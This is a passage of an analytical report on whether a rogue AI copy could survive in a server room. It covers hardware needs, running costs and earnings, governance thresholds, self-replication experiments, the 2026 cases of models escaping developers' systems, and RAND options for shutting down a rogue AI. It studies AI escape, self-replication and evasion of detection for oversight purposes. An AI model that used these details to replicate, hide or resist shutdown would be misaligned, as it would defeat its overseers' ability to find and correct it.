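The lag grows again until the next open release. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, or about three months. Epoch AI's general estimates are similar. It calculated an average of three months in October 2025 and later estimated four months for the first months of 2026.

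Open models trail further in some fields. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two 2026 models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026 the best open model in this field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind.

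These figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between open models and the true frontier is larger. Someone who stole the weights of such a model wouldn't have to wait for open models to catch up, but would need enough hardware to run it at its full size.

Raschka's dates also show how fast the size needed for K3's level has fallen. Ergo, which came out less than five months after K3, has 1.1 trillion parameters, about two fifths as many as K3, with 55 billion active. Its score equals a level that closed models first reached on June 9, 2026, while K3's equals one they had reached by the end of April, so Ergo scores higher. At K3's 4.25 bits per parameter, Ergo's weights would take up about 0.58 terabytes.

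### Skills shrink faster than facts

Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" for this trend in 2024. It concerns a quantity they call capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is the number of parameters a model of a fixed reference design would need to get the same benchmark score. For example, a 10-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 30-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or increased about twelvefold in a year.

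*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a similar rate in the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The size needed for an average score of 35 percent over six tests fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, and no model on it averaged more than 52 percent. But the step from K3 to Ergo suggests that the trend has continued for much stronger models. The parameter count fell by a factor of 2.5 in four to five months, and the densing law predicts a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 for that period. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single pair of models made by different companies.

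If the law held for another year, a model with about 225 billion parameters could match K3's benchmark scores in July 2027. Its weights would take up 120 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single B300.

Knowledge of rare facts shows no such progress. Li, whose quiz on obscure facts produced the disputed size estimates for closed models, also compared newer models with older ones of the same size, using 96 open models released up to April 2026. If the densing law applied to rare facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.2 points a month. Li found a change of −0.1 points, with a 95 percent range of −0.3 to +0.1.

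This finding holds up much better than the size estimates. The two researchers who criticized those estimates tried to overturn it, for example by allowing for differences between developers, but never found a change of more than 0.4 points a month in either direction.

Both results can hold because most benchmarks test skills, and one skill applies to many cases. A model that can solve quadratic equations needs no extra memory for the thousandth equation. To know the founding years of a thousand towns, however, it has to store each year separately, and a parameter can hold only a few bits of such knowledge. Better training can teach a skill to a smaller model, but it can't reduce the memory needed to store unrelated facts.

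Developers have several ways to make a model of a given size more capable. They train it on much more text, and Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. They also train small models on the output of large ones, and let models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the average output of reasoning models has been growing fivefold a year. On a small machine, longer outputs mean a longer wait and a larger cache, which takes up part of the memory saved by using a smaller model.

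How quickly the minimum falls therefore depends on the ability. Solving mathematics problems or writing code in a common language should fit on smaller and smaller machines, but broad recall will not. A tenfold difference in size corresponds to about 15 points in the first version of Li's test and 16 in the current one, so a 40-billion-parameter model would score 27 to 30 points below one of K3's size, however good its training. The smaller model can partly compensate by looking facts up, since the text of the English Wikipedia takes up only tens of gigabytes on a disk. But searching requires a rough idea of what to look for, and many rare facts that matter in expert work are hard to find this way.

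### Rules that watch large clusters

Most existing rules for powerful models are based on the amount of computation used in training. Rahman (2026) lists the main thresholds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶.

As training becomes more efficient, the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. Rahman gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, which is above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, and is clearly the stronger model. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but its main training run was also well below the threshold, at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

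Thresholds for clusters have a similar problem, and they are even less useful for tracking who runs a finished model. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A server with eight B300s can perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, if the chips are as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the slightly older ones in Rahman's list. One such server is enough to run K3, but it would take more than 5,000 to reach the reporting threshold.

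Scher and colleagues proposed a far stricter rule in 2025 that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A server with eight B300s has about as much computing power as 18 H100s, so it would need to be registered. Sixteen H200s can run the full K3 but would not need to be registered, because an H200 has more memory than an H100 and the same computing power.

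Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors strict limits on AI development, wants to add a memory threshold. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind mounted beside an accelerator. Sixteen H100s have that much. The threshold is meant to make it harder to train a large model secretly on many small clusters. Rahman estimates that it would add about 50 percent to the cost of a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations. It would also force the developer to use more sites and staff, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose the run. Rahman acknowledges that these estimates extend results from small experiments to models 10 to 300 times larger.

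A memory threshold would also burden more people than Rahman expects. Rahman argues that ordinary users would be exempt because a standard eight-accelerator server has 640 gigabytes. That is true for H100s, but eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes and eight B300s have 2,304, so a university that bought a single current server would have to register it. In one passage, Rahman sets the threshold at 4,000 gigabytes, which would exempt all of these servers. Regulators could raise the threshold as hardware improves, but each increase would also allow larger models.

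The threshold would miss some machines that can run K3. Sixteen DGX Sparks hold the full model, but the rule doesn't count their slower type of memory. People therefore couldn't reliably use either version of the rule to tell who is running a frontier model. The omission is acceptable in a rule about training, because the Sparks are far too slow to train such a model.

### Small models and controls that weaken

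Puri argues more broadly against relying on computing thresholds. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters run on consumer hardware, and Puri argues that they are enough for several kinds of harm, including disinformation and voice-cloning fraud. Lowering the thresholds to catch these uses wouldn't work well, since ordinary academic and business projects need more computing than harmful campaigns do.

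Puri accepts that limits on computing still restrict the scale of threats such as mass surveillance, but points out that some campaigns need little scale. The example is a set of 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts about Brexit, which some people believe influenced the vote, though that belief is much harder to support than the number of posts. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out all the campaigns studied. The argument is strongest for fraud and other harms that need only fluent text or speech, and weaker for abilities that only the largest models have.

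In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) argues that controls on dangerous AI can weaken even if governments leave them unchanged. In Sytsma's economic model, people acquire an ability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more people want it, and the authorities have more people to watch. Eventually the authorities may be unable to sustain enforcement. Export controls and similar measures delay this by raising the cost. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defenses and to control the things an attacker needs besides the model.

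The release of GLM-5.3 illustrates this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. The defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3 about four months after the announcement, in August. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 also has strong cyberattack abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but a US government center also tested GLM-5.3 and assessed it as the most capable open model for cyberattacks.

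Sytsma's model is deliberately simple, so it can't predict how long any control will last. Costs can also rise, as they did in 2026, when higher memory prices made desktop clusters more expensive. But such increases are small compared with a tenfold yearly drop in the model size needed for the same benchmark score. Costs should fall most slowly for abilities that depend on wide factual knowledge, so controls on the hardware for those abilities should last longer.

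## Whether a rogue copy could keep running in a server room

Five things have to be true at once for a rogue copy to keep running in a server room:

1. The model fits on equipment that the room can hold and power.
2. It runs fast enough to get things done.
3. Its work pays for the equipment and electricity, or somebody else does.
4. The power stays on, and someone replaces the parts that fail.
5. Nobody finds the copy and switches it off.

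For a model like Kimi K3, the hardware evidence strongly supports the claims about size and speed. The cost of a rogue copy is easy to estimate, unlike its income. Whether the copy stays powered, repaired and undiscovered depends more on people than on hardware.

### Size and speed

A server room with 50 kilowatts can run three copies of K3, or a stolen closed model of up to 10 trillion parameters if its weights take about 4 bits each. A model of that size with 8-bit weights would need more than 50 kilowatts.

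A rogue copy of a frontier-scale model needs a few large machines close together. A model of K3's size would run badly if it were spread over home computers. One layer takes up nearly 17 gigabytes, so a gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes can hold only one, and the whole model needs 93 such computers. If each internet link adds 20 milliseconds, a token spends almost two seconds in transit, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take more than five hours. The model would also stop whenever an owner switched off a computer that had no stand-in. A small model that fits on one gaming GPU avoids these problems but is much less capable.

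### One server's daily output

Take one server with eight B300s that runs K3 as a group of agents. LMSYS got 541 output tokens per second from 48 simultaneous agent sessions on eight GB300s, a closely related chip. Over a full day, that comes to:

541 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = 46.7 million tokens

Each of the 48 agents would write about 11 tokens per second. If each turn produces 444 tokens, as in the turns Chen and colleagues replayed, it would take about 40 seconds. Each agent would then complete about 2,200 turns a day, and the whole server about 105,000.

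The server also has to process what the agents read. Even if it reuses 95 percent of that input, it has to process about 7,000 new tokens per turn, or roughly 8,600 per second for all the agents. If each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations per second, this takes a little over half of the server's computing capacity, so the pace is plausible but doesn't leave much capacity to spare.

A DeepSWE programming task takes about 150 tool calls. At one call per turn, the server could attempt 700 of these tasks a day and, at K3's success rate, solve about 470. The strongest agents can handle larger projects. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organization that tests AI agents, describes agents that recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks.

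The 48 agents work around the clock and are very quick at some jobs, but K3 fails at about a third of the long programming tasks, and someone has to find out which ones. Counting the agents as 48 employees would therefore be misleading.

The number of agents a server can run depends heavily on the software and the length of the texts. Chen and colleagues' server, with duplicated caches, gained nothing from running more than eight sessions at once. Short requests are much easier to serve. At the 2,073 tokens per second that Spheron measured, a server would produce 179 million tokens a day, nearly four times as many as in the example.

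### What the copy would have to earn

If the server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, it costs $125,000 a year. Electricity, including cooling, adds $17,500 a year at the load ServeTheHome observed, bringing the total to $142,500 a year, or $390 a day. That is $8 a day for each of the 48 agents, or 56 cents for each programming task they attempt.

Customers already pay far more than that for similar work. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Claude Opus 5 costs $8.23 per task on CursorBench, another test of coding agents. The tasks differ in length and Opus 5 is a stronger model, but the gap is fifteenfold. A copy with steady work could probably cover its costs.

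The table shows which assumptions matter by varying them. The last column shows how much the copy must earn for each day one agent spends on paid work.

| Assumption | Cost per day | Income needed per agent-day of paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Example: bought server, 48 agents, always busy | $390 | $8 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $438 | $9 |
| Someone else supplies the server | $48 | $1 |
| The owner rents the server at Spheron's spot price | $1,294 | $27 |
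| The server lasts only one year | $1,418 | $30 |
| The software supports only 8 agents | $390 | $49 |
| Agents have paid work a tenth of the time | $390 | $81 |
| Rented server, with paid work a tenth of the time | $1,294 | $270 |
| 16 DGX Sparks, one agent | $78 | $78 |

The amount of paid work matters most, followed by the number of agents. With only eight agents, each one would work faster, so the real loss of output is smaller than the table shows. The life of the server also has a large effect, because a copy that expects to lose its equipment within a year has to earn back the purchase price much sooner. The price of electricity hardly matters.

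The copy's main difficulty in supporting itself is therefore finding enough work. To stay busy, the copy in the example needs hundreds of orders a day, a way to receive payment, and customers who trust it. It also competes with companies that offer K3 legally. Their larger installations have lower costs per task, and competition pushes prices down toward those costs. A stolen closed model would have fewer competitors, but it would probably need at least two servers, and its developer would have a strong reason to investigate anyone who seemed to be selling it. The copy might earn more from crime than from programming, but crime would attract the police.

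A human supporter makes it much more plausible that a rogue copy could keep running. Few individuals would spend $142,500 a year on this, but it's a small sum for a company, a criminal group or a government. Sixteen Sparks would reduce the purchase price to about $100,000 for someone willing to settle for a single agent. A supporter could also rent the room, sign the electricity contract and let in the repair technician.

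### Power and repairs

A copy without robots can't replace a failed accelerator. Assuming, for illustration, that each of the eight accelerators has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure is 34 percent in the first year and 81 percent over four years. Any failure would stop K3 until someone dealt with it. Somebody has to order the part, pay for it and give a technician access, though the technician doesn't have to know what the server is running.

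When a server is rented, the cloud company handles power and repairs. But renting costs more than three times as much per day as the purchased server in the example, and the company can end the rental at any time.

### Experiments in which models copy models

A copy has to be set up before it can keep running. The AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a benchmark called RepliBench to test how much of this work a model can do itself. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping the model running. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing time from a cloud company or passing a financial service's identity checks.

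AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with installing a model and keeping access to the machine, which matter more for keeping a copy running.

RepliBench scores each step separately, but a model that succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of four independent steps would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts. AISI concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to replicate under real conditions.

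In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy a model's weights and agent software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered a request. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead.

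| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Accelerators the copy needs | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 2 H100s | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 1 A100 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 1 A100 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | 33% | 15% |

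The last column, calculated from the study's counts, includes runs in which the model refused the task. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model because anyone with the weights can train it not to refuse.

Older models had trouble hosting a copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained control of the target in all 36 runs but finished copying the weights in only 8, and only 2 of the copies worked. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. RepliBench's 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can install a copy.

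Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one instruction. Without further human help, it set up a copy in the United States, which set up one in Finland, which set up one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, so it provides no evidence about whether a copy could last for months.

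The machines in these tests were unusually convenient targets. Each had a known address, an easily exploited security flaw, no active defenses and a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable machines with suitable GPUs.

That obstacle is far greater for K3. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen takes up 119 gigabytes, and the two H100s it needs rent for $5 to $8 an hour. K3 takes up 13 times as much space, needs a server that rents for about $54 an hour, and takes hours to copy over an office connection. Few computers could run it, and their owners tend to notice unauthorized use. The experiments are good evidence that models can copy mid-sized models, but nobody has published a comparable test with a frontier-scale one.

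A model can also replicate by training a successor instead of copying its own files. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, that write the program and the training text for their own offspring. The largest would fit in a few megabytes. Training a successor this way takes very little compute at that size but would take thousands of accelerators at frontier scale, so copying the weights remains by far the easier route.

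All these experiments measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, but they also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. A person can also instruct a model to replicate, as the researchers did here.

### The 2026 incidents

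Models from several companies entered outside computer systems during tests in 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the best-known cases. Nobody has publicly reported that any model's weights ran elsewhere as a result. An agent can send commands to a distant computer while its weights stay on the developer's machines, so entering another system doesn't by itself create a copy. The Batch's detailed account of the OpenAI case mentions no copied weights.

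The companies don't seem to have published evidence that rules out a rogue copy running in a server room. An essay on the OpenAI case, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that after every escape a developer should have to demonstrate to independent experts that no such copy exists, even though it describes a hidden copy as unlikely. This demand is reasonable because terabytes of outgoing data should leave a record that outsiders could check.

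### How much hardware is enough?

People who expect rogue copies to be hard to eliminate usually start from how little hardware each one needs. Many accelerators are privately owned and untracked, and some cloud companies reportedly rent out eight-accelerator servers without checking who the customer is. A copy could run in an ordinary office building. If many copies worked in separate groups, finding one group wouldn't necessarily lead to the others. Police and armies have had similar trouble wiping out hacker networks and insurgencies. Careful proponents of this argument claim only that governments might fail to shut down every copy even if they tried hard, not that the copies would control a large share of the world's accelerators or could take over.

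A common objection is that human-level AI needs far more hardware. One estimate is 128 H100s for a model at the level of GPT-4, about 1,000 for human-level AI, and perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 for clearly superhuman AI. If those figures were right, governments could keep track of every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model.

The estimate is out of date. K3 is much stronger than GPT-4 and runs on 32 H100s or eight B300s. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory, and nine tenths of that would hold about 135 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each. That is more than 13 times the high estimate of 10 trillion for the closed models of late 2026. A future system might still need a cluster that large, especially if its ability came from running thousands of agents at once. But smaller models would probably match many of its skills within a few years, so registering large clusters would only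 delay the problem.

Another objection is that even if a copy could run on a few servers, it probably couldn't accomplish much against legitimate users, who have vastly more. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, some 40,000 times as many as one server holds. A rogue copy with eight accelerators can't keep up with a company like that in AI research, unless governments have made the companies slow down. This is a strong argument against the copy gaining ground on AI companies but a weak one against its survival, because it doesn't have to outperform Anthropic to pay for electricity.

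The number of hiding places is limited because each one needs a complete model. K3 passes up to 129 kilobytes per token from one machine to the next. If the server's owner divided the model between two buildings to make it harder to find, a 1-gigabit connection between them would carry at most about 970 tokens per second. The example server reads and writes more than 9,000 tokens per second, so the connection could support only about five of its 48 agents.

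### Finding and switching off every copy

Having many copies helps only if their risks are independent. If the authorities have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of 100 copies, the chance that they find all of them is about 1 in 38,000. But the copies run the same model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and they may share suppliers, payment accounts or ways of communicating. One seized server could then expose many others. A hundred K3 servers would also cost about $50 million to buy and $1.75 million a year in electricity, and that much money is hard to raise without attracting notice.

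Current agents may be weakest at avoiding discovery. METR found that they performed significantly worse on challenges requiring stealth, strategic judgment and an understanding of what an adversary will do. This finding applies to models from mid-2026, and these abilities could improve quickly, as the ability to install copies did.

Switching off a server also doesn't destroy the model if someone has kept the files. K3's weights fit on a single large disk, which can store them without power, and anyone can download them again. For an open-weight model, shutting down a rogue copy means stopping a particular group of agents and deleting the plans they have saved. For a stolen closed model, the authorities would also have to find every stored copy of the weights.

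RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also examines three drastic measures that the United States might take, alone and at short notice, once a rogue AI had spread around the world.

One way to try to stop a rogue copy is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. It would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at three quarters of the pulse's peak strength or more. A building with metal walls and no windows would still reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack.

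Shutting down the internet would slow a rogue AI's spread but would not remove it. The easiest part to attack is the central servers for internet names, because nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, since there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, along with satellites and private networks. Even then, a copy in a server room would keep running on the weights on its own disk, though it would lose its online customers and its contact with other copies.

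The remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to occupy the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other options, partly because defenders could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to gather computing power piecemeal. However, nobody has built such programs, and they might also escape control.

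Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a widely copied AI, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning a joint response. This conclusion doesn't apply to a few copies in known places. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, which Vermeer thinks would probably work better when the authorities know their targets. Vermeer also assumes that the AI can function without human maintainers, which is far from true of a copy that depends on a repair technician.

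*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, and wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down affected systems to be in place before any such crisis. The exercises show how unprepared participants felt, but they do not show how likely such a spread is, because the scenario specified how far the agents had spread.

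### Surviving, growing and causing harm

A copy that survives doesn't necessarily grow. In the example, a copy that already owned its server would have to earn about $1,400 a day to pay for electricity and save $500,000 for a second server within a year. That is roughly $3 for every programming task it solves, which is possible only if it finds buyers for nearly all its work. If the number of servers then doubled every year, matching the 325,000 GPUs in Anthropic's agreement would take more than fifteen years. Doubling every three months would shorten that to about four years, but by then the copies would need tens of thousands of servers and hundreds of megawatts of power, which nobody could hide in server rooms.

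A copy that took over other people's machines could grow faster, as the chain of four computers suggests. Its growth would depend on how many suitable machines it could reach and how quickly their owners reacted. A 27-billion-parameter model could run on many more machines than K3, so less capable models can spread more easily.

A rogue copy could cause serious harm without expanding to more servers. Forty-eight agents could run many frauds at once or search software for weaknesses all day, and the damage would depend more on the model's skill than on the number of servers. Harm on the scale of Vermeer's scenario assumes an AI that controls important physical systems and doesn't need human help, and a server with eight GPUs provides neither that control nor that independence.

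Some people think a misaligned model is more dangerous inside an AI company than outside it. Inside, it may have access to far more accelerators, the company's code and the trust of its staff, while a rogue copy has to find its own money and equipment. But a rogue copy is harder to correct, because the developer has to find it before switching it off or retraining it.
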